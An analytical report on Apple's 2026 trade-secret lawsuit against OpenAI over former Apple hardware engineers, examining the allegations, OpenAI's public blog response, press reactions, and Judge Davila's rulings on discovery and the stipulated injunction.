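Apple is much vaguer about who did it. It blames OpenAI "and its cohorts", acting alone or with io, and it quotes no message to the partner. Someone may have lied to the partner, or the partner may have assumed that people it knew from Apple still had Apple's approval. The partner's employees could say which, so they would be among the most useful witnesses in the case.

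Apple's allegation about the power and battery supplier is weaker. It rests partly on OpenAI's use of Apple's internal terminology, but an engineer who has used a term for twenty years will probably use it in his next job too. The questions OpenAI allegedly asked matter more than the terminology, but Apple hasn't said publicly what they were.

According to Apple, OpenAI reduced the matter in court to "supplier relationships" and questioned whether all of these are confidential. That doesn't answer the charge about the metal finish. It would be a good answer if Apple were complaining that OpenAI had hired Foxconn, or had engaged Luxshare and Goertek for components. All three already supplied Apple, but Apple has no monopoly on them. A factory that serves both companies can pass on a secret even if neither asks it to. In light of the case, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned against sharing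 suppliers with a competitor without strict controls against "cross contamination" of trade secrets.

### Eleven more people

Law360 reported that Apple believed the 11 or more people it added on 3 August had kept or used its information. MacRumors described them more cautiously, as people who may have been witnesses or otherwise involved, and a witness hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

Apple gave some details about two of them. One met Liu and Peng before Peng's interview and discussed proprietary information about unannounced products. The other allegedly took screenshots before an interview. Apple had already described someone doing that in its July complaint, and if this is the same person, part of the August allegation is not new.

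OpenAI called these "vague accusations about other former employees" and predicted that Apple would keep making them. "Vague" is fair for most of the accusations about the 11, at least as made public, but not for the one about screenshots, which is specific enough to check. Apple could reasonably say that it was asking for discovery to get more specifics. Adding Liu, Tan and Peng to the 11 makes 14, the same as the number of employees whose devices OpenAI agreed in October to have copied, as Levytam reported. The match may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if they were the same people.

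Although Apple called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", the 11 are fewer than 3% of its former employees at OpenAI. A small group's actions can still reflect a company's policy if its managers directed them, so the allegations about Tan matter more than the headcount. But Desmarais's phrase "few bad apples" describes much less wrongdoing than Apple alleged in July, when it claimed OpenAI had been stealing "at every level".

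The number of people OpenAI hired is also weak evidence of its motives. MacRumors' *Apple Losing Talent to OpenAI* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI was offering stock grants that could exceed $1 million, along with less bureaucracy and more collaboration. A company trying to make hardware for the first time would want experienced Apple engineers even if none of them brought any trade secrets.

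### "Entirely new"

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI said it had "no use, need or desire" for Apple's trade secrets because it was building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple", according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. In October it told the court that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

Most of what outsiders know about the first device comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. A Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times described a portable, palm-sized gadget for the home, similar to a smart speaker. It has no screen, but its microphone and cameras let an AI assistant hear and see its surroundings. OpenAI had struggled with the assistant's personality, with privacy, and with finding chips powerful enough to run its models on a mass-market product. According to Claims Journal, Bloomberg has reported that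 the device will be shaped like a doughnut and cost more than $300.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had finished its first prototypes. In July 2026 a person familiar with its plans told Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that it still expected to announce the device that year and release it in 2027, though its review of Apple's claims could change this (MacRumors, *Apple's OpenAI Lawsuit Threatens iPhone Rival Plans*, 2026). OpenAI has also explored wearables and reportedly wants to make something like an iPhone eventually.

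So "entirely new" describes the first product better than the whole family. Even for the first product it is generous. An assistant that watches the room may well be a new idea, but small battery-powered speakers already exist, and Apple has sold a smart speaker, the HomePod, since 2018.

The argument depends on the product being different, but Apple's allegations are largely about how to make things. The secrets Apple lists include circuit testing, power management, ways to stop components from interfering with one another's signals, metal finishes, and the optimisation of parts for mass production. A palm-sized device with cameras, microphones, a battery and a powerful chip raises nearly all of these problems. The presentation on circuit-board testing that Liu allegedly downloaded could be useful even if the board isn't for a phone.

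Supplier knowledge carries over in the same way. A newcomer that knows which small firm makes a good component, what Apple demands of that firm and how Apple reserves capacity years ahead can arrange its own supply faster.

Apple also claims what it calls "negative know-how", meaning knowledge of what it tried and rejected. Suppose a company has to choose among six adhesives for a speaker casing, and each takes three weeks of heat and drop tests. Testing them one after another could take eighteen weeks. If a new hire remembers that five of the six failed Apple's tests, the company can test only the remaining one and finish in three. The finished speaker would contain an ordinary adhesive that anyone can buy, so taking it apart would reveal nothing of Apple's, even though Apple's work had saved the company up to fifteen weeks.

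This is also why a finished product can't prove that OpenAI used none of Apple's secrets. OpenAI can reasonably reply that engineers learn things at work and may take their general skill with them, such as knowing that a certain kind of adhesive softens in the heat. The results of Apple's unpublished tests on six named products look more like a secret, but plenty of knowledge falls somewhere in between.

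Apple makes this question harder to answer by defining its trade secrets very broadly. It claims that its knowledge of how suppliers, machinery and internal teams work together is "a trade secret in its own right". OpenAI called such claims "vague categories and catch-alls", and here it has a point. If knowing how Apple gets things made counts as a trade secret, every senior employee who leaves Apple takes one with them, and no company that hires them could truthfully say "do not have" about Apple's trade secrets.

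OpenAI's argument is more convincing for some of the material, such as the layout of next year's iPhone, which would be little help in designing a doughnut-shaped speaker. But its claim of "no use, need or desire" covers everything Apple has, and a company making its first consumer device could certainly use some of it.

### Did Apple get OpenAI's files?

On 14 October, hours before a hearing on the injunction, OpenAI accused Apple of benefiting from similar conduct. It told the court that an unnamed employee had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned (after six months, according to MacRumors). OpenAI alleged that this person had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI said the files included images of the hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information, and that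 the person had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives.

Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI asked for time to investigate whether Apple had or used the information, and perhaps to file counterclaims. So OpenAI was not yet claiming to know that Apple had the files. Apple replied that it has policies against using former employers' confidential information and had found no evidence for the claims. It said OpenAI was trying to distract from the "significant evidence" against its own employees.

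The timing looks tactical, but the accusation is serious. If somebody showed OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives, the executives would have had some reason to ask how that person got them.

The allegation doesn't show whether OpenAI has Apple's files. Two companies can each take the other's secrets, and Liu's downloads would be no more lawful if a colleague had taken a hundred of OpenAI's files to Apple. The allegation does show how easily one employee can take confidential material, which makes it harder for either company to be sure what its recruits have brought with them.

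It also undercuts OpenAI's argument about being "entirely new". OpenAI evidently thinks its manufacturing data and supplier information could be valuable to Apple, even though it says its device is different from anything Apple makes. If so, the same kinds of information from Apple could be valuable to OpenAI.

In its denial, Apple says it has a policy and hasn't found any evidence, which is close to what OpenAI said about itself in July. Apple didn't accept that answer and asked to inspect OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI could reasonably ask to inspect the devices of the employee who went back.

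## How did Apple and the press react?

Apple apparently never replied to the post directly. Its lawyers addressed OpenAI's published messages only by asking the judge to ignore them. Most commentators thought OpenAI had avoided the main accusations. But several writers, including one of the critics, ended up believing things about the case that OpenAI's own emails contradict.

### Apple's silence

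Apple did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment on 4 August, Nolan reported. After OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss, Apple referred Bloomberg to its July statement, which Claims Journal reprinted in full. In that statement, Apple said significant evidence suggested that "individuals employed by OpenAI" had wrongfully taken its confidential information, and promised to defend its teams' work.

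This is much milder than the complaint, in which Apple accused OpenAI of stealing "at every level". Courts generally don't allow defamation claims over what a party writes in a lawsuit, so Apple could use harsher language there, and journalists still quoted it.

Apple also had little new to say. It had already given its account of the February emails, and distinguished Liu's iCloud account from the third-party storage, in the injunction motion that OpenAI was answering. It had separately told The Information that its lawsuit had nothing to do with iCloud.

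Apple's closest thing to a reply was its 19 August objection to the outside evidence in OpenAI's motion to dismiss. That evidence included text messages and a copy of OpenAI's interview guide, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Apple objected only that OpenAI had used the messages too early, so the objection does not settle whether they are accurate or helpful.

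Apple's silence hurt it, though, because it left OpenAI and journalists to tell the story of the two surnames. The Washington Examiner reported in its headline that Apple had admitted emailing the wrong person. Only the thank-you note had gone to the wrong person, and Apple could have said so in one sentence. Apple was willing to comment on the case at other times, as it did in October after OpenAI's accusation about the employee who returned to Apple.

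### "The court of public opinion"

Reporters mostly explained the purpose of OpenAI's post and left readers to decide whether it was true. Nolan described it as an effort to point out flaws in Apple's accusations and perhaps win over the public, rather than a legal response. Jess Weatherbed reached the same conclusion in The Verge's *OpenAI drags Apple's lawsuit into the court of public opinion*. MacRumors summarised OpenAI's claims without assessing them. Moon (2026) quoted the post's title in her Engadget headline, *OpenAI says Apple 'is getting this wrong' after trade secret lawsuit*.

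Raconteur interpreted OpenAI's post as an attack on Apple's claim of urgency and said that companies rarely fight legal disputes so publicly.

Although OpenAI's post was not a court filing, its accuracy had to be judged by comparing its six paragraphs with the emails below them and with Apple's motion. John Gruber of Daring Fireball did this the next day, and M.G. Siegler went through the emails and messages in detail.

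### What the critics thought

Gruber wrote on Daring Fireball that he couldn't understand why OpenAI was treating the lawsuit as a public relations problem instead of a legal one. In Six Colors' *OpenAI*, Dan Moren wrote that the response reminded him of the old advice to lawyers to pound the facts or the law if either is on their side, and otherwise to pound the table. Gruber agreed that OpenAI was pounding the table. Moren also argued that a company with real evidence should say only that it will see the other side in court.

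That rule is too strict. OpenAI had real evidence about the February emails, and a company can make its case in public and in court in the same week, as OpenAI did.

Moltz complained in *This Week in Apple*, another Six Colors column, that OpenAI's points had "little to nothing to do with the legal facts" likely to decide the case. He is mostly right, except that Apple's delay matters for an injunction, and its handling of former employees' access could affect whether some files count as trade secrets.

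In *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*, BGR's Heisler (2026) thought OpenAI's post did a great job of getting headlines but hardly made Apple's claims less serious. He noted that OpenAI ignored the metal-finishing allegation and dismissed the one about job interviews. He was a little unfair to OpenAI about Tang Tan. In his reading, OpenAI merely implied that Tan would never harm Apple because he had worked there, but OpenAI also mentioned Tan's instructions to his team.

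Siegler's reaction was the most mixed. He called OpenAI's retelling of the February emails "fairly disingenuous", but thought its paragraph about Liu was much fairer. He thought the messages looked less like coordinated theft than bad judgement by Liu and the Apple employee who kept asking him things. He seems right about the messages but generous about the paragraph, where OpenAI blurred the iCloud files with the downloads Apple was suing over.

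Some MacRumors readers were harsher. One read all the messages and concluded that they didn't really prove or disprove anything. Another compared OpenAI's approach to "YouTube drama". Commenters on an Apple news site are hardly a fair sample of the public, though the first reader largely agreed with the columnists.

### The people it persuaded

HotHardware's *OpenAI Blasts 'Careless' Apple Lawsuit In Fiery Public Response* was the most favourable to OpenAI. The site thought OpenAI had refuted Apple's claim about February and embarrassed a company famous for perfectionism. But it warned that a sharp blog post doesn't get a federal lawsuit dismissed, and that Apple had reasons to continue, because a lawsuit can slow a rival that hasn't yet released its first device.

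In TechRadar's *OpenAI vs Apple text messages reveal something about Apple*, Lance Ulanoff read the messages as coming from a team that had lost the colleague who remembered why it had done things a certain way, not as evidence of corporate espionage. His reading is humane and fits the published messages well, but OpenAI chose which messages to publish. Ulanoff also thought the post and Apple's motion might together push the companies towards a settlement. OpenAI countersued in November.

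The coverage contained several mistakes. HotHardware reported that Apple's complaint made a major issue of documents on Liu's iCloud, but the downloads came from a different storage system. Ulanoff wrote that Apple's lawyer had confused Liu with Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, but the other man was named Wang. Even Heisler, a critic, inferred that from OpenAI's perspective it had "absolutely no idea" of Apple's concerns until the lawsuit, although Chang had received an email about them in February and OpenAI had published it on the same page.

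Most of the public would have read the post less carefully than these professional technology writers did, so it probably worked better as public relations than Gruber and Moren thought, though partly because it was misleading.

### Why answer in public at all?

OpenAI had decent reasons to respond publicly. By 3 August, Apple's version, including the "LOL" message, had been in the news for more than three weeks, and OpenAI had offered only a few sentences of denial. Claims Journal reported that the court had given OpenAI until 17 August to respond to the injunction request. Waiting until then would have left Apple's new accusations about 11 more employees unanswered for two weeks.

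OpenAI's motion to dismiss was ready two days later, so the post saved it very little time. But the post reached more readers, since few people outside the legal profession will read a 31-page motion, and OpenAI had to reassure employees, recruits and investors as well as persuade the judge. It employed hundreds of former Apple staff, some of whom had received letters from Apple's lawyers, and it presumably wanted to hire more. An Apple engineer with an offer from OpenAI would want to know whether the company stands by its people when their old employer sues them. Investors would have questions too, since OpenAI was preparing to go public and, by October, was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Claims Journal.

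Whizy Kim added in Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI getting this wrong?* that public opinion could matter if Apple gets the jury trial it asked for. Siegler similarly thought jurors might forgive someone for helping an old colleague. They might, but if the messages are admissible, OpenAI can show them to the jury at trial whether or not it published them online first. Any effect of an August 2026 post will probably have faded by then.

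Kim and Siegler both saw the post as a repeat of OpenAI's reply to Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* that the emails OpenAI published in that reply showed Musk had supported turning OpenAI into a for-profit business. Kim noted that Musk withdrew that suit but filed a similar one a few months later. According to Siegler, OpenAI eventually won after a trial that brought out embarrassing disclosures.

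Publishing Musk's emails didn't spare OpenAI a trial. Those emails were also much more useful to OpenAI than the mistake by Apple's lawyer, because they bore directly on Musk's complaint about a plan he had once backed. The lawyer thanked the wrong man for a phone call, which doesn't bear directly on whether anybody took Apple's files.

### Words that can come back

The main legal risk is that, under federal rules of evidence, Apple can generally use OpenAI's own statements against it, but OpenAI can't use them to prove that what it said is true.

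Suppose a customer accuses a butcher of giving short weight, and the butcher puts a sign in his window saying that his scales are perfect. The customer can show the court the sign alongside an inspector's report that the scales are wrong, but the butcher can't offer the sign as proof that they are right.

Mark Lemley said that letters between the lawyers are inadmissible, according to Stanford Law School. That wouldn't keep OpenAI's post out of evidence, because the company addressed it to the public.

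OpenAI's claim to have none of Apple's secrets is the obvious one for Apple to quote, and journalists have already used it against the company. In October, OpenAI agreed in court not to use the disputed secrets. The full headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) continued "it seemingly admits it has". That's unfair, because a company can promise not to use secrets it doesn't have. But the joke relies on OpenAI's flat denial, and it would have been weaker if OpenAI had said only that it had "no interest" in Apple's secrets.

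The messages OpenAI published in Liu's defence carry a similar risk. When Liu asked his former colleague to sign out of his iMessages, he warned that they "might get you in trouble". The warning was considerate, but it also suggests that, about two weeks before Apple says he first opened its network storage, Liu understood that looking at another company's information could get a person into trouble.

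Siegler said the messages make Liu look helpful but also show an OpenAI employee freely discussing Apple's projects with someone who still worked at Apple.

### Choosing which messages to show

Apple's most serious accusations about Liu's correspondence concern Yu-Ting Peng, his former Apple colleague. Siegler doubted that "Apple Employee #1" was Peng, partly because Liu calls the person "sir". He also wondered why OpenAI had published these messages and not the ones Apple complained about. He thought the omission looked "weird, at best".

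Before defending Liu, OpenAI could have asked him for his messages to Peng. It may not have had them, because they were on private accounts, but the iMessages were also on private accounts and Liu presumably supplied those.

Two days later, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that Apple had built its complaint on "selectively excerpted communications", Claims Journal reported. That may well be true, since complaints usually quote the worst lines, but the criticism is awkward because OpenAI published its own selection of communications the same week.

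A selection also looks worse if more comes out later. Kim warned that an injunction could give Apple access to OpenAI's devices and accounts, and so to more embarrassing material. More came out after four weeks, without an injunction, when Apple told the court on 31 August what it had found on Liu's MacBook.

The way OpenAI presented the messages also caused some needless suspicion. It laid them out in coloured bubbles like those in Apple's app. This amused Siegler, but Moren noticed that the font was wrong and concluded that OpenAI had re-created the conversations as a web page. HotHardware nevertheless called them "raw" transcripts.

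OpenAI could have re-created the conversation without inventing its content. Ulanoff pointed out that Apple hadn't confirmed the messages, but found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had made them up, and thought the heavy redactions made them more credible. Another small sign that they are real is that one of Liu's reactions to a message OpenAI published is in Chinese, probably because his phone was set to that language. A forger would hardly have thought of that. Still, a plain transcript would have served the same purpose and avoided the discussion of fonts.

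### Other people's conversations

OpenAI removed the names of the Apple employees, which protects them from the public but probably not from Apple. Few people can have been copying Liu's files on the day he left, so Apple can presumably work out who Employee #1 is. This person seems to have wanted only to finish a file transfer and get some technical questions answered. Siegler read the messages and found part of the employee's conduct "fairly damning". Ulanoff sympathized with the employee who asked to leave the group conversation after somebody else added them.

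The people whose messages were published were not suing anyone. Publishing the messages may also hurt OpenAI's recruitment, because friendships between former colleagues are a good way to find new hires, and anyone at Apple who texts a friend at OpenAI now knows that the conversation might be made public.

The redactions were also incomplete. OpenAI left someone's first name in the title of a travel spreadsheet, and Ulanoff was surprised that it hadn't removed the words "power block diagram". He tried to fill in the gaps and concluded that much of the conversation was about silicon-carbon batteries for a coming iPhone. He may be entirely wrong, but OpenAI had let journalists guess at Apple's secrets while trying to show that it respected them.

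OpenAI's response also exposed its own side to scrutiny by revealing Apple's concerns about Wang, whom Apple never sued. One MacRumors commenter thought the tone of Che Chang's email reflected badly on him as a general counsel.

### The rule for lawyers

Rule 3.6 of California's Rules of Professional Conduct restricts what OpenAI's lawyers may say publicly about the case. They may not make a statement if they know, or reasonably should know, that it is substantially likely to materially prejudice the proceedings. They may describe their client's defence and repeat what is already in the public record. They may also reply to recent publicity that they and their client didn't start, if the client needs protection from it, but they should say no more than necessary.

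The rule applies to lawyers, not companies, and OpenAI published the post under its own name. OpenAI's lawyers presumably read the post first, especially since it included the general counsel's emails.

The post very probably complies. A judge decides on the injunction, and judges are used to ignoring what the parties say about each other. A jury trial was a long way off, and Apple had started the publicity by suing. The phrase "oddly personal" would be hard to defend as necessary, but an unnecessary insult isn't a violation unless it threatens the fairness of the case.

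### The email Gruber preferred

Gruber thought an email that OpenAI's outside lawyer, Patrick Curran of Quinn Emanuel, had sent to Apple's lawyers on 20 July was "a far better response" than the post. Apple made the email public by attaching it to its injunction papers, presumably to show that it had tried to negotiate first.

Curran was replying to proposals Apple made on 15 July. He wrote that Apple wanted OpenAI to produce witnesses for questioning under oath but couldn't say who they should be. Apple also wanted forensic inspections, which need an agreed protocol for which devices the examiners copy and what they look for. Curran objected that nobody could write such a protocol around a phrase as general as "Apple confidential information". He proposed that Apple first identify its trade secrets, at least provisionally, and that the two sides then negotiate a detailed protocol. He said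 Apple's lawyers had already written that they "appreciate the need" to identify the secrets.

This argument is much stronger than the one about surnames, because it concerns what Apple was asking for. An examiner can search a laptop for a particular presentation on circuit boards, but searching for anything confidential to Apple would require reading almost everything on it, including the owner's private correspondence.

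James Gale, an independent lawyer at Cozen O'Connor, noted that Apple had sued in California without using the state's trade secrets statute, which he called one of the most robust in the country. He thought this was strategic, and that Apple may have wanted to avoid having to plead with "specificity and particularity" later, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Apple v OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's post didn't mention that Apple had yet to identify its secrets, although lawyers in the case had been arguing about it for weeks.

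Curran was also more careful about facts. In the passages Gruber quoted, he called Apple's case meritless and its allegations speculative, but he never said that OpenAI had none of Apple's secrets. If Apple found a stolen file on an OpenAI server, that would not show that he had lied.

He had an easier job, though, because he was writing to other lawyers about procedure and didn't need to persuade ordinary readers that his client was innocent. The critics' main complaint was that OpenAI avoided the accusations, and on that point his email is hardly better than the post. He dismissed the accusations as attacks on "ordinary business practices", a phrase that might cover a job interview but not tricking a factory into running Apple's secret process.

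Curran's practical advice held up well. Levytam reported that OpenAI had agreed in October to the copying of 14 employees' devices, which is much closer to the targeted search Curran had asked for in July than to questionnaires for hundreds of employees.

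## How did OpenAI's arguments fare in court?

By early December 2026, OpenAI's arguments had narrowed Apple's search for evidence but hadn't stopped the case. Judge Davila had set a trial for July 2027. OpenAI had said publicly that an injunction was unnecessary, but it had agreed to a court order that gave Apple much of what it wanted from an injunction.

### The motion to dismiss

In its motion of 5 August, OpenAI argued that Apple had not described its secrets specifically enough, had not shown that it owned anything the law protects, and had not plausibly alleged misappropriation.

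The first two arguments overlap, but a company can fail on one and pass on the other. Apple identifies its metal-finishing process clearly, but OpenAI could still argue that other manufacturers know how to do it. Apple also claims to own the way its suppliers, machinery and teams work together. That knowledge may well be valuable and secret, but nobody can tell exactly what the claim covers.

The misappropriation argument matters most to OpenAI as a company, because Apple would need facts connecting OpenAI to what Liu did even if it described a secret perfectly and proved that he took it. If Apple lost on all three points, it could still pursue Tan for breach of contract.

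OpenAI's lawyers reused much of the post. They repeated the story about the surnames, turned Apple's phrase "rotten to its core" against it, and called the suit "pretextual". According to Claims Journal, OpenAI says Apple's real aim is to stop employees from leaving for a competitor. That may be partly true, but a judge can't dismiss an otherwise valid claim because the plaintiff is also trying to frighten its staff.

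OpenAI's lawyers were more careful than its public post on one point. In the post, OpenAI said it did "not have, nor want" Apple's secrets. In the motion it claimed to have "no use, need or desire" for them, and in an October filing "no need or desire". Neither of the later phrases rules out that OpenAI had the secrets. The wording may have changed because lawyers who sign a federal court filing vouch that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts, and nobody had signed the post.

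Many of the points OpenAI most wanted to make did not help the motion, because Davila had to assume that Apple's allegations were true. He could not decide whether Liu opened the files as a favour to old colleagues, or whether Tan warned candidates to keep Apple's secrets to themselves. OpenAI's arguments were stronger when they worked even on Apple's version of events, as with its point that asking a question is not the same as getting an answer.

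### Apple's answer

Apple replied on 19 August with a 32-page brief. It answered the charge of vagueness by relying on *Quintara*, a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Davila. According to MacRumors, Apple argued that whether it has identified its secrets properly is a factual dispute for trial or summary judgment (a ruling after the parties have exchanged evidence).

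Apple's decision to sue only under the federal statute helped it here. California's trade secrets law makes a company identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before it gets any discovery about them, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara* that the federal statute has no such rule.

Apple also said that describing its secrets in detail in a public filing would amount to publishing them. That is true, but it is a weak excuse by itself because courts let companies file sensitive material under seal. Apple had a better answer available, which was that it had given OpenAI a list of 104 alleged trade secrets on 3 August, according to Faisal (2026), in *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104*. OpenAI's lawyers had been right to complain in July that they didn't know what the case was about. But they had had the list for two days when they filed their motion,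 although the motion challenges the complaint, not the list.

In its brief, OpenAI called its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. Apple used that wording against it, replying that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a case goes forward when both sides have a plausible explanation. OpenAI presumably meant that Apple's theory was weaker, and "at least" allows for that reading. But a defendant seeking dismissal at this stage should argue that the plaintiff's theory isn't plausible at all.

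The rest of the brief was the objection to OpenAI's outside evidence, and Apple was right about the general rule.

### What Davila decided about Rivos

Davila had ruled on a similar motion in August 2023, dismissing Apple's trade secret claims against the two Rivos engineers who merely still had access to Apple files.

That ruling legally supports OpenAI's complaint about "residual access". A former employee whose iCloud account still contains an old launch schedule is in a similar position to those two engineers. If Apple has nothing more against some of the 11 people it added in August, OpenAI should be able to get those accusations dismissed. The ruling helps Liu much less, since Liu allegedly accessed and downloaded files.

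OpenAI had already cited Davila's Rivos ruling for another purpose in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), filed against Elon Musk's company xAI. It used the ruling to argue that a company is not vicariously liable (legally responsible for what its employees do in their jobs) for somebody who never worked for it. The same reasoning could help OpenAI against Apple's allegations about job candidates. Someone who takes screenshots the day before an interview is still Apple's employee, so Apple has to show that OpenAI asked for them, or received them and had reason to know where they came from.

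### The case OpenAI had just won

The xAI suit is the better comparison because it involved the same defendant, the same federal statute and similar allegations of poaching engineers. xAI sued in September 2025, accusing OpenAI of hiring its staff and encouraging them to bring source code and other secrets.

OpenAI responded to xAI's allegations one employee at a time, pointing out how each fell short. An engineer named Xuechen Li allegedly uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account after an OpenAI recruiter sent him a link to a "cloud storage location". OpenAI said the link led to human resources paperwork, and that xAI never alleged that Li sent OpenAI the code. Li never joined OpenAI. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, did join, but by xAI's own account he first deleted the code he had taken. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "Mere access is not misuse" about the remaining employees,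 who had only had access to confidential information at xAI.

xAI had also alleged that Li gave OpenAI an interview presentation containing confidential information. OpenAI said discovery would show that the presentation never happened. Then it argued that even if it had, xAI hadn't said which secrets were in it or how OpenAI could have known. Only the second half could help with a motion to dismiss, and OpenAI's lawyers knew it.

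Days before the hearing, Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same federal district as Davila, told the parties she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion "in full", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). On 24 February 2026 she dismissed the case but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

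xAI rewrote its complaint, and on 15 June Lin dismissed it again, this time without another chance to amend. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging him to steal secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* summarised the failure as one of knowledge: xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

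Apple sued less than four weeks later. OpenAI had good reason to expect the same approach to work again, and it might for part of Apple's complaint. The four hundred hires are similar to the eight employees in Lin's case, but on a larger scale. The request for a "Technical Deep Dive" is close to asking someone to talk about past work.

Apple's case differs from xAI's in two ways. xAI couldn't point to anyone at OpenAI who had done something wrong, whereas Apple accuses OpenAI's chief hardware officer of asking candidates about unannounced products, by code name, when at least some of them still worked at Apple. Lin was also writing about a new hire's past work, and asking about that is much more innocent than asking people about work they are still doing for another company.

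The other difference is when Liu acted. In the xAI case, OpenAI wrote that xAI could avoid dismissal only by showing that OpenAI was vicariously liable for what its employees did with the secrets after they started there. Li never started, and Fraiture had deleted his copies. Liu's first alleged download came about two weeks after he was due to start at OpenAI. If he used an Apple file in his work that March, as Apple now says, Apple has the kind of allegation that OpenAI said xAI lacked. OpenAI replies that the files were irrelevant to Liu's job, but a judge can't settle that factual dispute on a motion to dismiss.

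Lin's rulings don't bind Davila, who was due to hear arguments on OpenAI's motion on 1 October. The motion was still pending two weeks later.

### What OpenAI had to hand over

Davila dealt first with Apple's request for early evidence. On 13 October he granted part of it, in an order that Bot Mutiny described in detail:

| What Apple asked for | What Davila decided |
|---|---|
| Forensic images the defendants had already collected | Granted |
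| Guides, scripts and presentations from interviews of Apple candidates for hardware jobs | Granted |
| All LINE messages between Liu and Peng since 1 January | Granted |
| Depositions (questioning under oath) of Liu, Tan and Peng | Granted |
| A deposition of witnesses speaking for OpenAI and io | Allowed, including on who does what |
| A deposition of a fourth person | Refused for now |
| All research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries | Refused at this stage |
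| Anything described as "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred until Apple defined the term better |

The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five for material they had already collected.

Davila accepted some of OpenAI's objections. He called the phrase "Apple Originated Information" "amorphous", which is close to what Patrick Curran, OpenAI's outside lawyer, had said in July about "Apple confidential information". He agreed that the requests were still broad and would be onerous to meet, and wrote that OpenAI's fear of Apple rummaging through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous". But he said OpenAI was ignoring the preliminary list of trade secrets that Apple had already supplied. That list weakened Curran's earlier argument that Apple wouldn't identify its secrets.

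Davila refused the request for the research documents, leaving them for ordinary discovery. This protects OpenAI's unreleased designs from a rival, at least for a while, but it also delays the best evidence on the metal finish. If OpenAI used Apple's process, its engineering records are an obvious place to look.

The order also clarified when Liu allegedly gave instructions to destroy evidence. Apple's expert dated them to June 2026, when Liu allegedly told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored", which normally means wiping them, and then to start using them more. This was before the lawsuit and before OpenAI promised to preserve evidence, so the instructions didn't break that promise. The defendants noted that Apple does not argue that either of them deleted or restored anything.

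Their own expert reported no evidence that Liu had used a supposed trade secret file with any AI platform. That helps address Apple's fear that a model might have learned from its secrets, but not the accusation that Liu ran the schematic in LTspice, which he could have done without any AI.

Davila declined to choose between the experts. But he accepted that logs and other traces on the devices might disappear, calling the concern "well-taken", and treated that risk as a good reason to hurry.

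### "Highly likely"

The next day Davila heard arguments on the injunction and said he was "highly likely" to grant one. An injunction would have been his first substantive ruling in the dispute, according to Claims Journal. He hesitated only over the scale of the forensic inspection, a "huge ask" that Apple's lawyer then narrowed to a few employees.

The judge's remark at the hearing was the closest any judge had come to a view on the merits, and it went against OpenAI. This time he could weigh the evidence, including Liu's messages and everything OpenAI had filed in reply. But the remark was not a ruling, and judges do sometimes change their minds when writing a decision.

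OpenAI's own denials may have made the judge's choice easier. He had to weigh the hardship to each side, and a company that says it has no need or desire for Apple's secrets can hardly complain that an order not to use them would hurt it. OpenAI had concluded instead in the post that an order against using something it didn't have would be pointless. That argument is fair, but it would persuade only a judge who was already sure that OpenAI didn't have the secrets.

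OpenAI didn't wait for the ruling. On the day of the hearing it agreed not to use the disputed information, Levytam reported. The two sides signed a stipulation on 15 October, and Davila approved it on the 16th. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The defendants will not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential or trade secret information.
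- They will preserve relevant evidence.
- Within 14 days, they will submit forensic images of their employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information, for Apple's expert to inspect.

Davila then declared Apple's injunction request moot, meaning that he no longer had anything to decide.

In July OpenAI had offered to do the first two of these voluntarily and had refused the third. Apple therefore gained an inspection and a judge's signature, so OpenAI can now be held in contempt of court if it breaks the terms. The wording also covers "confidential" information, which is broader than trade secrets, so Apple doesn't have to argue about which files qualify as trade secrets. OpenAI gave up less than it seems, because Davila had ordered it three days earlier to hand over the images it already had. In return it avoided a written opinion explaining why Apple would probably win, which xAI,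 iyO and any future plaintiff could have quoted.

### Did OpenAI admit anything?

AppleInsider's headline of 15 October about what OpenAI "seemingly admits" goes too far as a legal reading of the agreement. A defendant can promise not to do what it is accused of until the hearing without admitting that it ever did it.

The inspection complicates this a little, because OpenAI promised images of devices and accounts "that hold Apple information", which suggests it expected to find some. AppleInsider therefore had a point, since that clause is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's flat denial in August, at least as most readers would have understood it.

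But not all Apple information is a trade secret, and an employee's device may not belong to OpenAI. An old email on someone's laptop would count as Apple information under the agreement but might have no value to anyone. AppleInsider's summary gave a more convincing explanation than its headline: OpenAI was trying to limit the damage after hearing what the judge was about to do.

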